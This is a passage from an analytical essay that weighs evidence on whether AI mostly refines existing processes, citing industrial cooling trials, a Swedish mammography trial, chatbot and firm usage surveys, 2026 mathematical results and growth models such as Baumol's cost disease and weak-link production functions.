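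Drift means the plant gradually stops matching the data the model learned from. In a cooling plant, dirt and mineral deposits make a chiller less efficient over months or years, until a cleaning suddenly restores its efficiency. Temperature sensors also drift, and their readings jump when someone recalibrates them. Retraining the model daily helps, but it takes time to catch up after a sudden change.

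Rare faults are harder, because retraining can't teach a model about events that are missing from the data. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old controller, so a fault that happens once in ten years would probably not appear in them. Plants therefore keep fixed safety rules and people who can take over, but those people may lose practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews evidence of this from medicine. In one study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall.

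Engineers can't experiment freely on a live plant either, and a simulator is an imperfect replacement. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI controller for the heating network of a research factory in Germany. In simulation, the AI ran the network at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 cents for the standard rules. In a three-day run on the real network, the AI's cost was 8.6 cents, against 8.3 for the rules. The simulator's totals for electricity and gas had been within about 6 per cent of the measured ones over a two-day check. But the real network has too few sensors to show exactly how much heat is in storage, and the AI had to choose from a few fixed settings. Three days are too few to prove that the rules are better, but the result is a reason to distrust the 18 per cent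 saving in the simulation.

Much published work stops before this stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real use. Researchers often report how accurately a model forecasts demand without measuring how much energy the forecasts save.

### Data centres since 2016

In the best-known industrial example, DeepMind reported in 2016 that AI recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by 40 per cent. Operators had to carry out the recommendations by hand, which they found too laborious. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 AI was controlling the cooling directly in several of Google's data centres. The saving rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine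 months later as training data accumulated, even though Google kept the system within a narrow range of settings.

Both figures compare the AI with Google's own past performance. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40 per cent claim because it had not been peer-reviewed and other researchers could not reproduce it.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their system on past records alone, without a simulator, and in 2024 ran it for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let it control four of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. The cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy for each kilowatt-hour the servers used than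 they did under the standard controllers, and the rooms never overheated.

The top of that range is less certain than the bottom. The savings of 20 and 21 per cent come from comparing runs in October and November with a baseline from two days in May, so the time of year may explain some of the difference. The AI saved energy partly by slowing the fans and letting in slightly more cold water. The measure includes the fans' energy use but not that of the chillers that cool the water, so extra work for the chillers may have offset a little of the saving.

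Savings are smaller in other industrial systems. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports a saving of about 4 per cent for a factory's compressed-air system, compared with the controller already installed.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The most rigorous test of AI as a process improvement comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. This is mainly process optimisation because the service remained the same,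 although the AI replaced some second readings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later that screening had missed, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to Sánchez's review of the trial's three published analyses. The main outcome was the number of cancers that turned up between screening rounds (second row of the table), because extra detections are worth less if that number doesn't fall. The researchers set out to show that AI was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and they did. AI's result was better, but the difference could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer such cancers to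 18 per cent more. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

Further gains from reading the same images are also limited. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed about 1.6, so a perfect reader would have found at most 8, or 24 per cent more. The limit is lower if some of the missed cancers were not yet visible. Finding more would require a different kind of scan or more frequent scans.

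### The arithmetic of limits

The same reasoning applies to costs. The largest possible saving from an item is its share of total cost multiplied by the largest possible cut in that item. If energy is 30 per cent of a factory's costs and its use can fall by half at most, saving energy can't cut total costs by more than 15 per cent, however good the AI is. If materials make up half of the costs and the factory wastes a tenth of them, eliminating the waste would save another 5 per cent. With a total saving of 20 per cent, the same budget would produce at most a quarter more.

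A large percentage saving in one part of a process can therefore be a small saving overall. DeepMind's 40 per cent cut in cooling energy was a 15 per cent cut in overhead, the energy that a data centre uses for everything except its computers. If the overhead before the cut was 12 units for every 100 that the computers used, the data centre's total consumption would have fallen by about 1.6 per cent.

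In one room that Zhan and colleagues studied, the cooling units used 4.4 units of energy for every 100 that the servers used, and the AI reduced this to about 3.5. Even a controller that cut the cooling units' energy use to zero could save only the remaining 3.5. The chillers outside the room offer further savings, but those are limited too.

### Physical floors

For many processes, physics or chemistry determines the limit on energy savings, which was assumed here to be half of current use. Cement plants heat limestone until it breaks down into lime and carbon dioxide. The reaction alone absorbs about 1.8 gigajoules of heat per tonne of pure limestone. If a kiln uses 3 gigajoules per tonne for this step, perfect control could save at most 40 per cent, by preventing heat from escaping through the walls and the chimney. The reaction also releases 440 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne of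 limestone, and adjusting the kiln cannot change that amount because the carbon dioxide comes from the rock itself.

Cooling has a floor that moves with the weather. The minimum work needed to pump heat from a cold place to a warmer one is

*W = Q · (T_hot / T_cold − 1)*

where *Q* is the amount of heat and the temperatures are in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. Moving 1,000 kilowatt-hours of heat from water at 7°C into outdoor air at 30°C takes at least 82 kilowatt-hours. If the air is at 15°C, the minimum is 29, and if it is colder than the water, the heat flows out by itself and only the pumps and fans need power. One of Google's operators told Gamble and Gao how surprised he was that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual.

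Each floor is specific to a particular process and requirement. Servers that tolerate warmer air need less cooling, and a cement made with less limestone releases less carbon dioxide. Both changes lower the floor, but they are redesign or product innovation rather than optimisation. Floors are therefore good evidence for premise 3 as long as the process stays the same, but they provide little evidence of what happens once engineers replace it.

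### When small refinements compound

Small gains can multiply into a large one, but only if enough of the cost is avoidable. If each round of improvement cuts the remaining cost by 3 per cent, costs halve in 23 rounds. But if only 15 per cent of the original cost is avoidable, each round can cut only what is left of that part. The table compares the two cases from a starting cost of 100, assuming that each round in the second case removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable cost.

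| Rounds | Each cuts 3% of the whole cost | Each cuts a fifth of the avoidable part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 | 73.7 | 86.6 |
| 20 | 54.4 | 85.2 |
| 50 | 21.8 | 85.0 |

The first round is the same in both columns, so a company can't tell from one successful project which column describes it. The second column is the realistic one for a plant whose equipment and product stay the same.

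Savings at different stages of production do not multiply either. If a process has ten equally expensive stages and AI saves 10 per cent at each, the total saving is 10 per cent. Small reductions in error rates, however, can compound strongly. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, about 61 per cent of chips survive. Halving the error rate at every step raises that to 78 per cent, which is 28 per cent more working chips from the same factory. The gain still ends when every chip works, at about 1.6 times the original output.

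Gains can compound for much longer when companies also replace the equipment. In its 2016 announcement, DeepMind said Google was getting about 3.5 times as much computing from the same energy as five years earlier, a gain of about 28 per cent a year. Google had designed its own servers and invented new ways to cool them. Better control of existing cooling equipment could not have produced that gain. The objection therefore holds against applying premise 3 to a whole industry over decades, because each redesign creates new things to optimise.

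### When cheaper production leads to wider use

The other objection is that a cheaper product finds more buyers, so the effect on the economy can exceed the original saving. The size of the difference depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose the factory with the 15 per cent ceiling reaches it and passes the whole saving on to its customers. If they buy about half a per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in price, sales rise by 8 per cent. If they buy about 2 per cent more, sales rise by 38 per cent. The weak response is typical of goods like table salt, because people need only so much of them. A strong response is more likely when a lower price opens up new uses.

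Wider use can also cancel a saving of energy or materials. That would not happen in this factory unless sales doubled, because energy use per product has halved. The danger is greater when AI makes energy cheaper to produce. Chandrashekar (2026), in *AI Productivity Gains Could Raise Emissions Across Energy-Intensive Manufacturing*, reports on a model of the world's energy economy in which AI raises productivity in both fossil fuels and renewables. In the model, annual carbon dioxide emissions rise by 0.5 to 1.8 billion tonnes, though nobody has yet observed such a rise. Preventing it would require productivity gains in renewables four to five times as large as those in fossil fuels.

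Even if buyers respond strongly, output normally rises only once, unless wider use funds the next improvement or makes it easier to find. That might happen when the process is AI training.

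## What AI is used for today

Premise 2 of the optimisation view is that most use of AI refines work people already do. AI companies publish analyses of what people type into their systems, and statistical offices ask firms what they use AI for. Both kinds of evidence support the premise if every use counts equally. The support is weaker if uses are weighted by their value, and part of it comes from how researchers label the data.

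### What people ask chatbots to do

The best-known study of ChatGPT dates from 2025. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot, worked with a Harvard economist to classify 1.58 million randomly drawn messages for it. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up 28.3 per cent of the messages, writing 28.1 per cent and requests for information 21.3 per cent. Programming made up only 4.2 per cent, according to the newsletter Forked Lightning.

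Writing was the most common use at work, making up 42 per cent of work-related messages to ChatGPT. Sherwood News reports that users mostly wanted to change or improve a text they already had. Across all messages, 49 per cent asked for information or advice and 40 per cent asked ChatGPT to complete a task. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that people are now more than twice as likely to want a finished output at work as outside it.

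These studies miss much of how companies use AI. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it leaves out company accounts. It also leaves out Codex, OpenAI's agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably understates business and technical uses.

Anthropic's users are more technical. *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Economic Index, analysed a million conversations with its AI model, Claude, from one week in February (Anthropic, 2026). Programming and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on the Claude website. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19 per cent, down from 24 per cent three months earlier, so use had become less concentrated. But almost every task in the sample had appeared in an earlier sample.

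That last result is weaker support for premise 2 than it looks, because the method would probably produce it whatever people used Claude for. Anthropic matches each conversation to an entry in O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks that make up existing American jobs. Even if someone uses Claude for work that nobody has done before, the conversation gets the label of the nearest existing task. A chemist who designs a new kind of battery and one who tests a standard battery could both end up under "analyse chemical compounds".

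In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent. In work conversations, documents and reports were the most common, at 20 per cent, and emails made up 7 per cent. This classification avoids the catalogue of old tasks but has a similar weakness, because a "document" can be a routine memo or the plan for a new business.

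### Delegation is not the same as novelty

Anthropic also separates automation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. Asking Claude to translate a document is automation, and so is asking for an edit and then adding "make it more casual". Augmentation includes working through several versions with Claude, having it check something, and learning from it. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) classed 52 per cent of conversations on the Claude website in November 2025 as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. Augmentation's share had risen slightly by February 2026.

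People delegate more when they use agents. In the June data, someone producing a blog post in a chat typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, the typical blog post session had one human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chats. About two-thirds of the gap is because people delegated more when doing the same tasks, and the rest is because they asked for different things.

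Full delegation was still uncommon among expert users in 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. Respondents differed on whether that meant work that needed no checking or only a light check.

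None of these shares tests premise 2 directly, because how much work people delegate to AI doesn't show whether they are doing anything new. A company can let AI process all its invoices and still do the same thing as before. A biologist who spends weeks debating the design of an enzyme with an AI may end up with a new product, despite having delegated very little.

In the Anthropic survey, employees also estimated how much of their work with Claude would not have happened without it, and the average answer was 27 per cent. Much of this extra work refined existing projects, for example through documentation, additional testing, and charts that engineers would have liked but couldn't justify the time for. Some of it was exploratory, and one researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to a problem.

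The pattern is similar in science. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions, although Anthropic estimates that it takes up 27.6 per cent of researchers' time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important for results than data analysis. Researchers were using AI most for an established step of their work, though an analysis can reveal something new.

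### What firms use AI for

Business surveys cover firms regardless of which AI product they use. The largest recent one, a supplement to the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, ran from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of the firms using AI used it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development, and 41 per cent in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses.

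The steel furnaces and cooling plants of the previous section are unusual uses of AI. More typically, an office worker uses it to work with text. Among firms whose workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), 85 per cent reported using it for writing or editing, 50 per cent for searching for information or technical help, and 47 per cent for analysing documents.

In the survey, 66 per cent of the firms using AI said that it helped with tasks without replacing them or creating new ones. Another 25 per cent said that it helped with tasks and also replaced tasks, created new ones or both. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 71 per cent of the firms that had replaced any tasks had replaced only a small number, and that just 2 per cent of AI users had cut jobs because of AI.

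These are the best figures in favour of premise 2, because they come from a national sample and concern what AI does to the work. But "helping with a task" can include helping to develop a new product. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the Census Bureau asked about AI only in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, then widened the question to any business function. Under the old wording, a furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no.

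European statistics offices ask companies more directly what they use AI for. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that over 34 per cent of companies using AI used it for marketing and sales and over 27 per cent for administration, according to IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies*. Ireland's Central Statistics Office gives more detail for 2025, as shares of all enterprises, not just those using AI.

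| Purpose of AI use | Share of Irish enterprises |
|---|---|
| Business administration | 7.8% |
| Marketing or sales | 5.4% |
| Research, development or innovation | 5.4% |
| Accounting or financial management | 4.7% |
| Production processes | 3.3% |
| Logistics | 1.5% |

Administration is the most common use, as premise 2 would predict. However, more firms use AI for research and innovation than for production, so firms are not using it only to improve existing processes. The table doesn't measure how much the research uses matter, because it counts a firm that summarises patents with a chatbot the same as a firm that designs drugs with AI.

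### Studies of products and processes

Economists have studied whether AI helps firms mainly by improving how they work or what they sell. The two best-known studies use data from before ChatGPT, when AI mostly meant systems that made predictions or recognised images.

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson, 2024) measured American firms' investment in AI from 2010 to 2018 by the share of employees with AI skills, using CVs and job advertisements. Firms with a substantially larger rise in that share (one standard deviation) had about 20 per cent more sales growth over the eight years and registered more trademarks and product patents. The paper found no clear rise in productivity, where savings from better processes should appear.

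Growing firms can afford to hire more AI specialists, so growth could have caused the investment. To deal with this, Babina's team compared firms by their earlier hiring links with universities strong in AI research. Firms with these links could recruit AI specialists more easily when demand took off, for reasons that had little to do with their later sales. The results held up, but they are a poor guide to ordinary users of AI, since a firm that employs AI specialists can build AI into its products, while most firms today just subscribe to a chatbot.

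Christian Rammer, Gastón Fernández and Dirk Czarnitzki found more mixed results for Germany in *Artificial intelligence and industrial innovation* (2022). About 5.8 per cent of German firms used AI in 2019. The study linked AI to about €16 billion of annual sales of products that were new to the world, or 18 per cent of all such sales in Germany, and to about 6 per cent of the cost savings that firms made through new processes.

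The two percentages are not directly comparable, because most of the revenue from a new product goes on making it, whereas a cost saving is a gain in itself. New products may also take sales from old ones. But the study shows that a technology can contribute to new products and cut costs at the same time, even when few firms use it.

Newer evidence on this question is thinner. The Census team found that firms using AI in more functions also tended to perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money for experiments. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* cites a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that 34 per cent of enterprises use AI to deeply transform core processes and products. That figure combines process redesign with product innovation, and respondents largely had to decide for themselves what counted as "deeply".

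Interviews give a better idea of where AI creates value. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved process redesign, with jobs and workplaces reorganised around AI. The companies are Anthropic's customers and not a representative sample of the economy, but the finding suggests that the most common uses and the most valuable ones differ even within the same firm. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that OpenAI's business customers first used AI internally, for tasks such as finding information and drafting documents, while leading firms increasingly build it into the products and services they sell.

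### The discoveries of 2026

The strongest evidence against premise 2 as a description of what AI *can* do comes from a few results in mathematics and biology.

One concerns 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. Given a list of conditions, each involving up to three statements that can be true or false, the task is to determine whether any combination of true and false satisfies them all. With *n* statements there are 2^*n* combinations, so trying each one quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows. Researchers had found better methods, but in all of them, adding some fixed number of statements still doubled the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no method could avoid this doubling.

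In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. With the new algorithm, the number of additional statements needed to double the work keeps growing as the problem gets larger. A computer checked the proof, and researchers posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its internal models had also found the core algorithm, without human input.

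This is new knowledge. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard, and those results have now lost their support. Software won't necessarily run faster, because an algorithm can be faster than others on enormous problems but slower on every problem of a practical size.

In November, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins through reasoning and code, work that biologists usually give to specialised models. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs, or one in nine, bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Binding is only an early requirement for a medicine, which must also be safe, survive in the body and have a useful effect there.

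### A faster Fourier transform

The Fourier transform is harder to classify. It breaks a signal into the frequencies that make it up, and engineers use it in audio, medical scanning and radio. The standard fast method, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, OpenAI proved in November that about *n*√(log *n*) steps are enough in the standard model of such calculations, and that no method in that model can use fewer.

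For a million data points, log *n* is about 20 (using logarithms to base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so the old formula gives about 20 million steps and the new one about 4.5 million. The ratio of old steps to new is about 4.5, and it rises only to about 5.5 for a billion points. Both formulas leave out a constant multiplier, which can be large for a new method, so in practice the new method might be only slightly faster, or slower.

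An engineer who installed the faster method in a scanner would get the same image with less computing, which is process optimisation. But finding the method was a mathematical discovery, and adjusting the old one would not have produced it. Whether the example counts for or against premise 2 depends on whether one considers the engineer's use of the method or the system's discovery of it.

The case also shows that refinement can require the kind of ability that believers in a singularity have in mind. We can't tell from the fact that an AI is making an old procedure more efficient whether it is adjusting a setting or inventing new mathematics. However, the November result includes a lower bound. If no method in the model can use fewer than about *n*√(log *n*) operations, even an AI far more capable than any human can't improve the procedure much further within that model. This supports premise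 3, that refinement brings bounded gains, and here the limit comes from mathematics rather than heat or chemistry.

### Coyle's argument about what people want

Even a great discovery adds little to the economy if few people have a use for it. The economist Diane Coyle builds on this point in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy. Most economic studies of AI focus on how much it could raise productivity, and Coyle thinks they neglect what the higher productivity would be for. In her view, economic value comes from meeting people's needs, so growth depends on there still being problems that people want solved. A technology therefore stops driving growth once it has solved a problem cheaply.

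One of Coyle's examples is artificial light. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. Electricity generation now makes up only about 2 per cent of Britain's economy, and printing 0.5 per cent, though the modern economy could not exist without either. As AI's work becomes cheap, Coyle expects its share of the economy to shrink too, and growth to shift to other things, perhaps human relationships and trust.

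Refining an existing process can't, alone, save more than that process's share of total cost. Even free electricity generation would release only about 2 per cent of the economy's resources. Any larger gain has to come from new uses of electricity, as it did when cheap power made refrigerators and computers possible.

Coyle's argument therefore counts against both forecasts. People who expect a singularity can't infer rapid economic growth from rapid progress in AI capability, because there may be no demand for most of what AI can do. But if AI only made existing products cheaper, it would eventually bring little growth, so something beyond premise 2 has to happen for AI to matter as much as electricity did. Coyle calls AI's potential for discovery "clearly immense".

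The argument does not include an estimate of how fast the economy could grow. If cheap AI helped people solve many problems they cared about, the economy could grow very quickly even as AI's share of it fell. In its early stages, an intelligence explosion would need only one kind of customer, the laboratories that want better AI.

### How the measure changes the answer

Far more uses of AI refine existing work than create something new, but larger projects count for more when use is measured by spending. The cost of running an AI depends mostly on tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. In the June data on work conversations, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times as many as the median, or at least 15 times as many as an explanation. Among OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced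 64 per cent of all output tokens in June 2026. By this measure, those companies now use AI mainly to carry out long tasks, some of which create new software, rather than to answer questions.

Computing cost is still only a rough guide to value. Conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn about twice as much. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A short warning about a dangerous combination of drugs may be worth more than a long report. OpenAI makes the same general point about its own figures.

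Ranking the uses by their eventual value could reverse the order, but nobody can measure that value yet. One designed protein that became a successful medicine might be worth more than millions of improved emails, but if none does, the emails will have been worth more. The German and American studies suggest that new products can matter more than a count of uses implies, although both studies concern an older kind of AI.

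### Why early uses are weak evidence

Present uses of AI are an unreliable guide to future ones because AI and its users are changing. In August 2025, most of the Anthropic employees surveyed could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees did. The two figures measure different things, and Anthropic is an extreme case, but the direction is the same elsewhere. The Next Web reports that requests to Codex for tasks that would take eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

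Older predictions based on what AI was doing at the time have had mixed success. In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued some years ago that AI solves problems only where people can define the task very narrowly or supply many precise examples. He expected AI to reach every industry, with results in proportion to the effort invested. Nobody could have supplied examples of a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, because none existed, but the task was narrowly defined and a computer could check the answer. Chollet's description of where AI works has therefore held up better than the modest conclusions he drew from it.

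Firms' stated reasons for using AI do not reliably predict its effects. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compared early adopters' reasons with what later happened in their industries and found that the two did not consistently match. A firm may adopt AI to save labour and end up with a new service, or the reverse.

Another reason to expect AI to refine existing processes first, whatever it does later, is that the results are easier to check. OpenAI notes that agents took hold in software because existing code gives them clear context and tests make the results easy to verify. The same holds for many other familiar tasks. A manager who already knows what a good sales report looks like, and what it costs to write, can judge within an hour whether AI does it better. A new kind of product has no earlier version to compare it with, so the first sign of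 its value may be whether anyone buys it.

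## How unautomated tasks limit the gains

Economists use Hulten's rule, named after Charles Hulten, to estimate how much a technology raises productivity across an economy. Under this rule, total factor productivity rises by the share of the economy that the technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving there. If AI makes a tenth of the economy's work 20 per cent cheaper, productivity rises by about 2 per cent. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

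The rule can quantify premise 3 of the optimisation view, that refinement brings bounded gains, but only with values for both inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report two estimates for the decade after 2024. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

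Over ten years, those figures add up to less than 1 per cent and about 7 per cent. If AI cut the cost of the work it affected by 20 per cent, the lower total would imply that it affected less than 5 per cent of the economy, and the higher total about 35 per cent. Both estimates predate the use of AI agents for programming tasks that take a working day, so the affected share may well be larger now. But even at the higher estimate, world growth would rise only from about 3 per cent a year to 3.7 per cent.

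Hulten's rule is accurate only for small cost savings. When a task becomes very cheap, its share of total cost changes, and the effect on output depends on how much productivity rises in the other tasks.

### Weak links

In 1993, Michael Kremer, whose population model was described earlier, published a theory about weak links in complicated processes. A weak link is a task that nobody can skip or replace, and it limits the output of the whole process however well everything else works. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains the theory using the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because its rubber seals, called O-rings, had become brittle in the cold and leaked.

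How much an unautomated task limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe. Between zero and one, every task is still essential, but doing more of one helps a little. Above one, enough of one task can replace another entirely.

With an elasticity of 0.5, tasks combine like the legs of a journey. Suppose a commuter spends 12 minutes of an hour's drive on a motorway. Even if the car could cross the motorway instantly, the drive would still take 48 minutes, so improving the motorway can raise the average speed by at most 25 per cent.

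The general case needs a production function, a formula for how tasks combine into output. Let *F* be the output of the tasks that AI will make free, *R* the output of all the others, and *e* the elasticity. Total output *Y* is given by

*Y^((e−1)/e) = a · F^((e−1)/e) + b · R^((e−1)/e)*

where *a* and *b* are fixed weights. When *e* is below one, the exponent (*e*−1)/*e* is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as *F* grows without limit. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the right-hand side equals the share of income that those tasks earn. If the tasks that become free used to earn a share *s*, the right-hand side falls to (1−*s*) times its old value. Raising both sides to the power *e*/(*e*−1) then gives

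*new output / old output = (1−s)^(−e/(1−e))*

At *e* = 0.5 this is 1/(1−*s*), the same as for the commuter. The table shows output as a multiple of its old level when part of the economy becomes free and unlimited.

| Share made free | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
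| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by 2 per cent if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and by 0.9 per cent if it were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider making all cognitive work free, assuming that it is half of paid work. Workers receive about two-thirds of national income, so cognitive work would account for about a third of the economy, and making it free would raise output by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

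Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, presented the argument to a wider audience in an essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). In one of its illustrations, described by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up 50 per cent of the economy's inputs, but output rises by only 19 per cent. The formula gives that figure if the elasticity is 0.2. At 0.5, the same change would double output.

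The formula also leaves out a possible gain by keeping the output of the other tasks at its old level, as if the people whom AI replaces did no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, *R* would double in this illustration, and output would rise to about 2.4 times its old level instead of 1.19 times. Few accountants could retrain as electricians in a year, so the immediate effect is closer to the lower figure. Over a generation, as young people chose different careers, output could get much closer to the higher one.

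The elasticity is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti base their value on studies of how easily machines and buildings replace labour. Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed many such studies and argue for an average of 0.3, while estimates in two other papers are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits, because firms in the data could also automate more tasks, which makes labour look easier to replace than it is within a fixed set of tasks. Making half the economy free raises output by 35 per cent if the elasticity is 0.3, but fivefold if it is 0.7.

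### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also change what people spend money on. Suppose an economy consists of two tasks that start equally costly. The output of one grows 10 per cent a year, the other never improves, and the elasticity is 0.5.

| Year | Output of the improving task | Total output | Growth over the next year | Improving task's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.8% | 50% |
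| 10 | 2.6 | 1.44 | 2.6% | 28% |
| 30 | 17 | 1.89 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50 | 117 | 1.98 | 0.1% | 1% |

Progress on the improving task never slows down, but the task becomes so cheap that further gains hardly matter. Nearly all income goes to the task that isn't improving, and total output never reaches 2. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied it to AI and suggested that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

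Computers have followed this pattern since 2000. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 per cent. In *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones suggested that AI's share of income might shrink in the same way, because its price may fall faster than its use grows. Coyle makes a similar argument about artificial light.

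While computers' share of income fell, the share going to all capital, including machines and buildings, rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, capital's share falls when machines get better at the tasks they already do and rises when they take over new ones. The fall in computers' share is therefore good evidence about what happens when a technology keeps improving at the same tasks, but weaker evidence about AI, which may keep taking over new ones.

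People who do the remaining tasks can benefit. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to radiologists doing more than reading scans, so automating part of their job can make the rest more valuable. Where AI can do the whole job, as with self-driving taxis, he expects wages to fall.

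### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation has contributed to growth, using American data for private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four other industries from 1987 to 2017. In their model, either people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper.

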